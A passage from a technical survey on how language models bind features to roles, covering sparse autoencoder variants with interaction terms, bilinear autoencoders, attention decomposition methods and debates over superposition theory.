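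Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a direct test, which is to look for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant features. The test needs many pairs because some matrix will fit any list of pairs exactly if the starting directions are linearly independent. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit to 1,000 pairs could therefore mean nothing. A convincing test needs more pairs than dimensions, and a matrix fitted to some of the pairs must also predict the rest. Another option is to take the matrix from an attention head's weights instead of fitting one.

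Nobody appears to have published this test on SAE features, so there is no direct evidence that echo features exist in trained language models. The closest result is Lee and colleagues' factored Othello probe, which built its directions from shared parts. However, those directions were not SAE features, and the probe was just as accurate on a random code.

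## Can a decomposition method represent interactions between features?

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), a feature contributes the same direction to the reconstruction regardless of which other features are active. Some newer autoencoders also multiply features together. These products can represent a meaning that only a combination of features has, but they don't by themselves show which items belong together.

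### Adding products to the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the word "Starbucks" to illustrate the problem. An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, which hides any connection with "star" and "coffee". Or it can activate "star" and "coffee" together, which would look the same if the two features merely happened to occur together. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder,

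z = S(ReLU(Eᵀx + c)),

where E is a matrix, c is a constant vector, ReLU sets negative results to zero, and S keeps only the strongest coefficients. The decoder has two extra terms:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

Az is the ordinary sum of directions, and b is a constant vector. The list z ⊗ z contains every product zᵢzⱼ, and B gives each product its own direction. Γ gives each product of three coefficients its own direction. λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training, and if both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

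Suppose "star" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has (0, 1, 0), and the product of their strengths contributes along (0, 0, 1), which stands for brands. If "star" has strength 2 and "coffee" has strength 3, the sum is (2, 3, 0) and the product adds (0, 0, 6). If either feature is absent, the product is zero and so is the third entry.

With 16,384 features and the 768-entry vectors of GPT-2 Small, the full B would contain about 206 billion numbers. PolySAE therefore first shortens z with a matrix U that all three terms share. For the second-order term, it takes the first few entries of Uᵀz (64 are usually enough), squares each one, and maps the squares back to the activation space. Each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of z, so squaring it produces products of pairs, as in (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². This method adds only about 3% to the SAE's parameters on GPT-2 Small, but the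 direction for every pair of features has to be a combination of the same 64 directions.

### Do the products improve the dictionary?

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE. For each of many labels, such as a text's language or the occupation of the person a biography describes, they picked the feature that best separated texts with the label from those without it, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. They scored the classifiers by F1, which penalises both missed and false detections. PolySAEs scored about 8 percentage points higher on average, with differences ranging from 0.7 to 12.3 points across the 12 combinations of model and SAE type.

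These scores measure the encoder's coefficients, not the products in the decoder. They suggest that training with products leads the encoder to learn more useful individual features. The average advantage shrinks to about 5.5 points when the classifier can use five features instead of one, and for one type of SAE on Gemma the ordinary version is then 7 points ahead.

PolySAE did not reconstruct activations better either. Its error was slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 combinations and lower in three, even though its decoder can do everything an ordinary SAE's can. If products of features accounted for much of the activations' structure, the error should have fallen.

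The researchers also checked whether the decoder gives large weights to pairs of features just because they often occur together. Across pairs, interaction strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both features were active. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same frequency. This contrast is partly expected, because covariance is calculated from the activations and so tends to track co-occurrence. The low correlation shows that the decoder weights do not simply copy frequencies, but it does not show that they represent composition, since random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

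More direct evidence comes from asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each interaction matched the concept that its two features would form together. Of 70,000 pairs, 12% scored above 0.9. In another experiment, the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and measured whether this made the model more likely to produce a word for the combination. With PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions, GPT-2 named a controversial cross-border pipeline as Keystone XL, while with the ordinary SAE's directions it named the Trans Mountain pipeline. Adding PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank in 71% of 324 trials. But the researchers did not add the direction for the two features' product, so the experiment does not test the interaction terms.

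### Reconstructing products of the activation's entries

Bilinear autoencoders do the multiplication in the encoder. In the version that Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, applied to language models, each latent, or entry of the code, is a quadratic form:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx.

This is a weighted sum of all products of two entries of x. If Wᵢ is the outer product uvᵀ, the latent is (u · x)(v · x), which is large only if both inner products are large. If Wᵢ is wwᵀ, the latent is (w · x)².

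The autoencoder's target is xxᵀ, the outer product of the activation vector with itself. For x = (2, 3), this matrix has rows (4, 6) and (6, 9). The decoder is linear and reuses the encoder's weights, and a shortcut computes the reconstruction error without building the matrix. Since x and −x have the same outer product, this target makes them indistinguishable.

Dooms and Gauderis looked for curved structures that an SAE would break into pieces. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, (u · x)² + (v · x)² has the same value for every day, so one latent can describe the whole circle. They used the autoencoder's weights to choose groups of latents that seemed to interact in layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, found the three most important directions for each group, and plotted the model's activations along them. The first digits of years formed a circle, and different uses of "new" formed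 a triangle. They inspected about 50 plots by eye, found some nonlinear structure in roughly half, and published the most interesting ones.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Qwen 3.5 and again judged the shapes by looking at plots. One latent grouped references to the United States into small clusters around the separate tokens of "U.S.". Another placed uses of "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Latents that combined several squared terms had lower reconstruction error than latents with only one in every layer compared, which is evidence that the extra dimensions capture something real.

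The individual latents were unstable, though. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity shared 15 to 50% of their latents, although their overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues left causal tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the models use these shapes.

### Swapping the colours

We can test whether any of these methods represents binding by giving the network a scene with a red square and a blue circle, then one with a blue square and a red circle, and checking whether any latent differs.

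Multiplying features that carry no role does not distinguish the two scenes. All four features are active in both, so any product of them is the same in both. The products would distinguish the scenes only if the network multiplied colour by shape within each object before adding the objects together.

| | red × square | red × circle | blue × square | blue × circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Add objects, then multiply* | | | | |
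| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Multiply within objects, then add* | | | | |
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tensor product representation multiplies within each object before combining the objects, whereas PolySAE multiplies coefficients that describe the whole vector, which no longer records which features were paired. Koromilas and colleagues present PolySAE as a tractable relative of Smolensky's tensor products, but it has no separate roles. Since zᵢzⱼ equals zⱼzᵢ, the product of "dog" and "man" is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

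No other decoder could fix this, because a decoder always produces the same output from the same code. The limitation even affects the Starbucks example. If "star" and "coffee" had the same strengths at a token unrelated to the company, and the same other features were active, PolySAE would add the same "brand" component there.

A decomposition method can represent interaction between features without representing binding, and vice versa. In an interaction, two features together have a meaning that neither has alone, as "star" and "bucks" do in "Starbucks". Binding specifies which features go together. "Red square, blue circle" need not mean anything beyond its parts, but a reader has to know which colour goes with which shape.

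### When the activation vector already contains the binding

If the network's vector differs between the two scenes, a method that reads only that vector can pass the test, but so can an ordinary SAE. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an apparent example. Each prompt named two people, a subject and an indirect object, and the model had to complete the sentence with the indirect object's name. An SAE trained on the final position had at least one feature for each of 16 names that was much more active when that person was the indirect object than when they were the subject. These could be role-tagged features, but the indirect object is also the word the model is about to produce, so a feature for "the next word is Mary" would behave the same way.

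Conjunctive features could also pass the test, but labelling a latent "red triangle" doesn't show that it does. An SAE may learn such a latent because the colour and the shape often occur together, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. If the network only adds features, the latent will respond in the same way to a red circle beside a blue triangle.

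An SAE may also fail to isolate a binding that a vector contains. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines a transformer whose first layer marks each stored fact with an address, roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector. Linear probes read the combined address with 100% accuracy, and patching it changed the model's answers. SAEs trained on the same activations preserved the model's accuracy but did not have clean features for the combined addresses. That is less surprising if the address is a sum, because an SAE should then tend to learn separate features for the entity and the relation.

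Bilinear latents have one potential advantage here. Suppose a network stores each object in one of two slots, with separate directions for "red in slot 1", "red in slot 2" and so on. A single latent could compute

(red₁ × square₁) + (red₂ × square₂).

Such a latent would be 1 if red and square were in the same slot, whichever slot that was, and 0 if they were in different slots. No linear feature can do this, for the same reason that no weighted sum can detect whether a biter and its victim are of the same kind. None of the structures that Dooms and colleagues describe is a latent of this type, so it remains a theoretical possibility.

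### Dictionaries of differences

A method can also use two tokens at once. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed training a dictionary on the differences between tokens' activation vectors, in the hope of finding "relation features". If the vectors for a verb and its object always differ by the same offset, that offset should appear in many differences, and a dictionary could learn it without grammatical labels. Reversing the subtraction flips the offset's sign, so the method could also represent which token has which role.

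Nobody appears to have published a test of this idea on a language model. The closest precedent, *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words* (2017), used older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. It compared four ways to represent the relation between two words: subtracting their vectors, adding them, multiplying them entry by entry, and placing them end to end. Subtraction was the most accurate on every dataset. But the paper tested general relations, such as the one between "man" and "woman", not relations that hold only in one sentence.

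Binding IDs would also be awkward for a dictionary of differences. If "green" and "square" have the same ID vector, subtraction cancels it. The dictionary would then represent a bound pair by the absence of any ID feature, and unbound pairs by many different ID features. Most of the 499,500 token pairs in a 1,000-token text are also unrelated, and their differences would mainly reflect what the words mean.

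Some relations may be represented by a bilinear form rather than a difference between vectors. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compared three kinds of probe. The first treated a relation as a fixed difference, and the second as a linear map from the subject's vector s to the object's vector o. The third scored the pair as sᵀMo, with a different matrix M for each relation. The third probe's accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers of models that could reverse the facts they had learned, for example by inferring that B is A's child from the fact that A is B's parent. The bilinear form can represent which entity is the subject and which is the object, because sᵀMo generally differs from oᵀMs. A bilinear autoencoder loses that distinction because it puts the same vector on both sides.

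*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) uses determinants to look for order among two or more tokens. Swapping two vectors reverses the determinant's sign. For example, (1, 0) followed by (0, 1) gives 1, while the opposite order gives −1. The paper tests whether tokens that take part in a relation have a characteristic sign, which would be a property of the group rather than of any one token. This method tests for relational structure but does not learn a dictionary of relations.

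### Dictionaries built from roles and fillers

Wattenberg and Viégas also propose factoring a dictionary's features automatically. A factored dictionary would learn a set of roles and a set of fillers and build each direction from one role and one filler, instead of learning thousands of unrelated directions. It would list "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" as two uses of the same filler, so it could pass the colour-swapping test and also show how the features are related.

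So far, the evidence for such factors comes from supervised fits, such as those by McCoy and colleagues, in which researchers supply the roles. An unsupervised version would have the same problem as the Othello probe, where a factored description fitted even a random code, so it would have to predict directions for combinations left out of its training.

The word "binding" can be misleading in this area. *AlignSAE* (2025) adds a "binding loss" to an SAE's training, which ties one latent to each relation in a fixed list. At the end of a question, the latent indicates which relation the question is about, but it does not record which entities stand in that relation.

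### Decomposing attention between positions

Attention already compares pairs of tokens by matching queries with keys, so researchers can ask which features on each side produce a given score.

Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning*, represented interactions between features in three layers of GPT-2 Small without using labels. They trained one dictionary for queries and another for keys, with 2,400 features each, to reproduce where the heads attend. They then removed every pairing of a query feature with a key feature that made little difference. Only 25,000 to 51,000 of about 69 million possible pairings remained, counting each head separately, and the attention patterns were still close to the originals.

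Some of the remaining pairs made sense. For instance, in heads known to copy names, one key feature was active on names, and several query features attended to it for different reasons. Many others were opaque, and 80 to 95% of the dictionary features were never active after training. The name feature would fail a swap test on its own because it is active on every name in the text and does not determine which one the head should copy.

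Recent studies have developed this approach in several directions:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace a whole attention layer with many simpler heads, only some of which are active at a time. These give cleaner versions of familiar behaviours, such as continuing a repeated sequence.
- *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks attention scores into components taken from the head's own weights. In a toy model, a few components explained the score only when a relevant pair of features was present. In Pythia, scores generally came to depend on fewer components as training progressed.
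- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use fewer attention connections and then finds the features on both sides of a connection. In one example, features for "large" and "opposite" help route the information that the model needs to produce "small".

The clearest results on binding come from the query–key study by Lee and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. For a chosen property, such as the object's place in the list, they calculated

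ΔC = (average of qkᵀ when the property matches) − (average of qkᵀ when it does not),

where q is the query at the last token and k is the key at a box's label. If everything else about the two sets of keys is the same on average, it cancels. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the pairs of query and key directions along which a match raises the attention score. Place in the list took two or three such pairs, and the identity of the object took nine or ten.

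They then exchanged these components between the correct box's key and another box's key. For the head, this is equivalent to swapping the two boxes' contents. Exchanging either component moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The method therefore passes the swap test with directions that the model uses.

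It can also split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to the object's identity and a remainder that these two properties don't explain. In one example, the order component favoured a wrong box, a mistake that someone looking only at the final attention weights could easily miss.

The method's main limitation is that researchers must choose the property before they can compare matches with mismatches. In toy models, it also failed to recover the right number of dimensions when the head had to store its features in superposition. Lee and colleagues leave an unsupervised version to future work. They note that such a version may find several components that all make a head attend to the same token, with no obvious way to interpret each one.

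## Can superposition theory account for binding?

Superposition theory does not restrict what a feature can represent, so its defenders can answer the critique by treating "dog as agent" as a feature. They can also reply that the known binding codes are themselves sums, that attention carries the relations between tokens, or that a list of features is useful even if it leaves out relations.

### Bound items as extra features

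With 10,000 fillers and three roles, such as agent, patient and recipient, a network needs 30,000 role-tagged features, plus perhaps 1,000 for verbs. If it instead has a conjunctive feature for every combination of agent, verb and patient, it needs 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10¹¹ features.

Storage space is no objection to this reply, because the hundred billion conjunctive features take up less room than the 31,000 features. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout needs at most on the order of k² log m dimensions, where m is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. "The dog bit the man" activates three of the 31,000 features, so k² log m is 9 × 10.3, or about 93. It activates only one of the hundred billion conjunctive features, so k² log m is 1 × 25.3, or about 25.

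A network also has to compute which features are active, and that takes a much larger network than storing them does. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. Storing them can take as few as log m neurons. Ignoring constant factors, m log m is a few hundred thousand for the role-tagged features and a few trillion for the conjunctive ones.

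But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this bound depends on several assumptions. One is that the problem includes a choice of which pairs to detect. An arbitrary list of pairs takes many parameters to specify, whereas "every pair" takes almost none. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a way to detect every pair among m features with few neurons when few features are active at once. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both i and j shows whether features i and j are both active. About m^(2/3) neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 features, that is roughly 460 neurons, compared with 50 million if each pair had its own.

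The method is efficient because different pairs share features. Suppose each feature has a list of 0s and 1s showing which neurons it feeds into. To read out a pair, the method averages the neurons that have a 1 in both lists. The pair's readout direction is therefore the entry-by-entry product of the two lists, which is a compressed tensor product. A network can handle an enormous number of combinations if it builds them by a rule like this. But combinations built by a rule are not unrelated features, and a catalogue that omits the rule leaves out what lets the network handle so many.

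A network that had to learn each triple separately also could not represent one it had never seen. Even if the training text described a trillion events, there would be only ten per triple on average, and most triples would never occur because some events are far more common than others. CLIP seems to combine each colour with each shape in its own way, and it does poorly on unfamiliar objects. Language models appear to do better, since formulas with shared parts can predict their vectors for many word–role pairs that were not used to fit the formulas.

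Simple role tags fail when one vector represents two events. Conjunctive features solve this problem, but only if the network forms them before it combines the events into one vector.

### One feature per combination or one per part

*Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023), discusses this choice using examples of coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989). The table applies three of the codes to four colours and four shapes, with neurons that are either on or off.

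| Code | Neurons needed | Two objects at once | New combination of familiar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | Unambiguous | Needs its own neuron |
| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | Often ambiguous | Works |
| A different on–off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | Often ambiguous | Needs its own pattern |

Olah calls the eight-neuron code's strategy "composition" and the four-neuron code's strategy "superposition", and argues that the two compete. Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible states. If features can occur in any combination, n features need 2ⁿ states, so four neurons can represent only four of them. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 16. Sparse features fall in between, because combinations that rarely occur leave states free for other uses. Superposition therefore achieves its huge capacity only when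 few features tend to occur at once, which is also why k matters so much more than m in the calculation above.

The 16-neuron code is the only one that always keeps two objects apart. A tensor product gives the same code when the colour vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the shape vectors are too. Therefore, only tests on new combinations of colour and shape can show whether the network has 16 unrelated features or eight parts and a rule for combining them.

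Olah also points out that a linear probe could detect "red" in this code by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though the code has no feature for red. For the same reason, a probe that detects "dog" in any role does not show that the network has a role-free feature for dogs.

Wattenberg and Viégas note that binding by matrices, as in Ax + By, uses superposition to create composition, since it stores two codes in the same dimensions. It therefore does not fit neatly on either side of Olah's division.

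### Binding codes that are sums

Defenders can also point to the known binding codes. Binding IDs and tensor product representations (TPRs) both work by adding vectors, which seems to support the linear representation hypothesis.

If "dog as agent" counts as a feature, a TPR is a special case of a sum of features in which the feature vectors are constrained. With 10,000 fillers and three roles, a plain sum allows 30,000 unrelated vectors, whereas a TPR builds all 30,000 from 10,003 filler and role vectors. Zhang and McCoy object that treating each filler-role pair as its own concept requires too many concepts and does not capture how they are related.

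Whether the binding codes count as linear also depends on the definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah acknowledges that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim more important and divides it into two requirements:

- **Composition as addition.** Features that are present together add up.
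- **Intensity as scaling.** A stronger presence of a feature makes its vector longer without changing its direction.

A feature may then occupy several dimensions, as the days of the week do when they form a circle. But Olah writes that if representations are not linear in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to reconsider questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

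Tensor product representations meet both requirements, since doubling the strength of a filler doubles its outer product with the role. The onion code in small recurrent networks meets only the first, because lengthening a token's vector makes it represent the same token at a different position in the sequence.

Binding IDs are a less clear case. They add to a token's content as required, but in Llama 2, distance along the order direction indicates which pair a token belongs to rather than how strongly a property is present. Olah's definition could still accommodate this if the IDs lie on a curve in several dimensions, with a different direction for each pair. Later experiments found that the indices occupy two to five dimensions, which is consistent with such a curve but does not establish that there is one.

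This reply preserves the claim that activations are sums of directions, but not the claim that a person can understand each direction in isolation, because a binding ID is informative only when it matches an ID at another token. Even if every vector is a sum of features, reading a binding across two tokens takes a multiplication, because no weighted sum can detect whether two IDs are the same.

### Attention as the carrier of relations

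Attention multiplies vectors from different tokens. A defender of superposition theory can therefore argue that the theory always included both features and circuits, the connections through which features affect one another, and that the circuits represent the relations.

The best-known method for finding circuits originally left out how attention patterns are computed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a network of sparse features and drew graphs of how these features influence one another on a given prompt. To make the influences linear, they froze the attention patterns. They recorded how much each token attended to the others and treated those weights as constants. The graphs therefore show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. They report that in many cases this made the graphs "essentially useless".

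For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show how the model chose that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the token "B" without showing how the model connected that letter with 1945. Ameisen and colleagues mention a binding ID as one possible explanation.

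Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. If SAEs describe the vectors at both tokens as sums of features, a head's attention score is

score = the sum, over all i and j, of aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for constants and errors.

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of feature i at the token that receives information, and bⱼ and vⱼ are the strength and direction of feature j at the other token. W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features.

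In the Aunt Sally example, the method identified two steps. First, a feature for first names at "Sally" matches a feature for titles at the "Aunt" before it, and heads copy to "Sally" the information that this person is an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the attention computation, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

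Another experiment shows a relation that is in neither token's list of features. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found heads whose scores rise when the colour fits the object and others whose scores rise when it doesn't. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow". Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in the queries changed which heads attended to "banana" and switched the answer to "No". The knowledge that yellow goes with bananas is therefore partly in W.

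This is good evidence that circuits can carry relations. It also changes the basic unit of a feature-based description to a pair of features with a weight. With a hundred active features at each token, a single attention score has 10,000 such pairs.

The cases that most resemble binding remain unexplained. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and Aunt Ruth, both names will have the feature for an aunt's name, so something else has to distinguish them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that position should matter when there are several names with titles, and leave this for future work. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, part of the attention score comes from information that is not in the residual stream. The method explains individual scores, but doesn't automatically show why one token scored higher than the others. In the World War II example, it showed that the heads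 attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but reconstruction errors hid how that feature reached 1945. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the applications they still want to study.

Other methods make different compromises:

- Multitoken transcoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, replace an attention layer with sparse features. Each feature uses a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, so the patterns themselves remain unexplained.
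- The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and MLPs with sparse components. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and they list the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each attention component.
- Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++, which finds small subspaces that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It needs only one run of the model and no replacement network.

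Lee and colleagues come closest to explaining binding in their study of queries and keys, but only for properties that they chose in advance.

Methods that start from SAE features can also miss order indices and other markers. If the SAE has no features for these markers, their contribution ends up in the error terms. So even if we assign relations to circuits, we still need to find the markers that the circuits match.

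### When an incomplete list is enough

Olah notes that imperfect theories can still be productive. For many tasks, it is enough to know that a concept is present. A feature list can show that a text is in French or that a request involves malware. It can also show an intermediate step, such as "spider" in a question about an animal that spins webs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that standard, a partial description counts as understanding wherever its predictions are good.

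Researchers who study features already accept that their lists are incomplete. Anthropic used an SAE to find 13 million features in a version of Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Since Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections, Olah estimates that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found. He compares dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars.

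The comparison works for coffee shops, which a larger dictionary might include. But a larger dictionary helps with relations only if its features include roles or combinations.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" and suggests features for tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. This list would be very useful to someone looking for articles about tennis finals, but it would be the same if Nadal had won.

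Some tasks depend on knowing who or what fills each role. Someone monitoring a model for deception has to know who is deceiving whom, but Dawlah and colleagues found almost no readable information about roles in the J-space. An access-control system has to distinguish "Alice may read Bob's files" from "Bob may read Alice's files", and a medical record has to distinguish a drug that caused a symptom from one that relieved it. In these cases, the missing information could reverse the decision, and nobody could tell from the list that anything was wrong.

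Wattenberg and Viégas similarly argue that the binding mechanisms they survey might be useful approximations even if they don't capture everything a network does. Both sides can therefore accept incomplete models, but they disagree about which tasks matter most and whether a larger catalogue will eventually cover them.

### Can anything fail to be a feature?

If any direction can be a feature, superposition theory can describe every possible set of activations, because each vector could have its own feature. The theory would then be compatible with binding only because it is compatible with any set of activations. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker recalls giving up on deciding whether the linear representation hypothesis is true and instead trying to find out what it means.

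Peng and colleagues respond by adding the assumptions that each vector is a sum of at most K features, that the directions are different enough for the features' strengths to be recoverable, and that every set of K features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that the features are then essentially unique. No other dictionary of the same size describes the vectors exactly with at most K features at a time, and no dictionary of any size can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some vectors.

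Bindings may not satisfy the last assumption, because "dog as agent" is usually either present or absent. If "dog as agent", "bite" and "man as patient" always have strength 1, their sum is a fixed vector, which a dictionary could include as one conjunctive feature instead of three separate ones. The theorem rules this out only when the strengths vary. It also requires any three features to occur together, including three agents with no patient. The theorem therefore can't show whether a network represents an event with role-tagged features or with one feature for the whole event.

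The theory does make testable predictions about SAEs. As an SAE grows, it should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into single vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features:

- About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%.
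- Both general and specific features were easiest to find in the two largest sizes. A feature for words beginning with "a", for example, became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs and then recovered.

These results are hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary, so they largely rebut that objection for features in general, but not for binding. Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, none of which involved roles. Their theory also can't accommodate a rule connecting "Nadal as winner" with "Nadal as loser". Even if both were persistent features in every large SAE, they would still be unrelated under the theory.

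Even in a controlled setting, a network may use different features from the ones researchers define. Lee and colleagues trained an attention head on artificial data with two variables, each made up of several independent coordinates. When the head had enough dimensions, it handled each coordinate separately, so its units were smaller than the researchers' variables.

The TPR hypothesis rules out more possibilities than superposition theory because it predicts the vectors for new pairs. In GPT-OSS-20B, these predictions are correct for most tasks but not for arithmetic. Where they are correct, the TPR hypothesis explains binding better because it is more restrictive, even though every TPR is also a sum of features.

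The table compares the main readings of superposition theory with the evidence.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of features that carry no role | Many features describe content alone | Single vectors can distinguish subject from object |
| Activations are sums of features, which may include roles or combinations | Replacing one word–role vector usually has the intended effect | Some variation depends on combinations of words, though further features could absorb it |
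| A feature's direction gives its meaning and its length gives its strength | TPRs meet this condition | The onion code, and possibly order indices |
| Each direction has a meaning of its own | Many SAE features are recognisable | Binding IDs work only by matching |
| The directions for bound items are unrelated | CLIP seems to treat each colour–shape pair separately | Shared parts predict many unseen word–role pairs in language models |
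| Features and attention together carry relations | Pairs of query and key features explain some attention choices | No direct contradiction, but position and competition between tokens remain partly unexplained |
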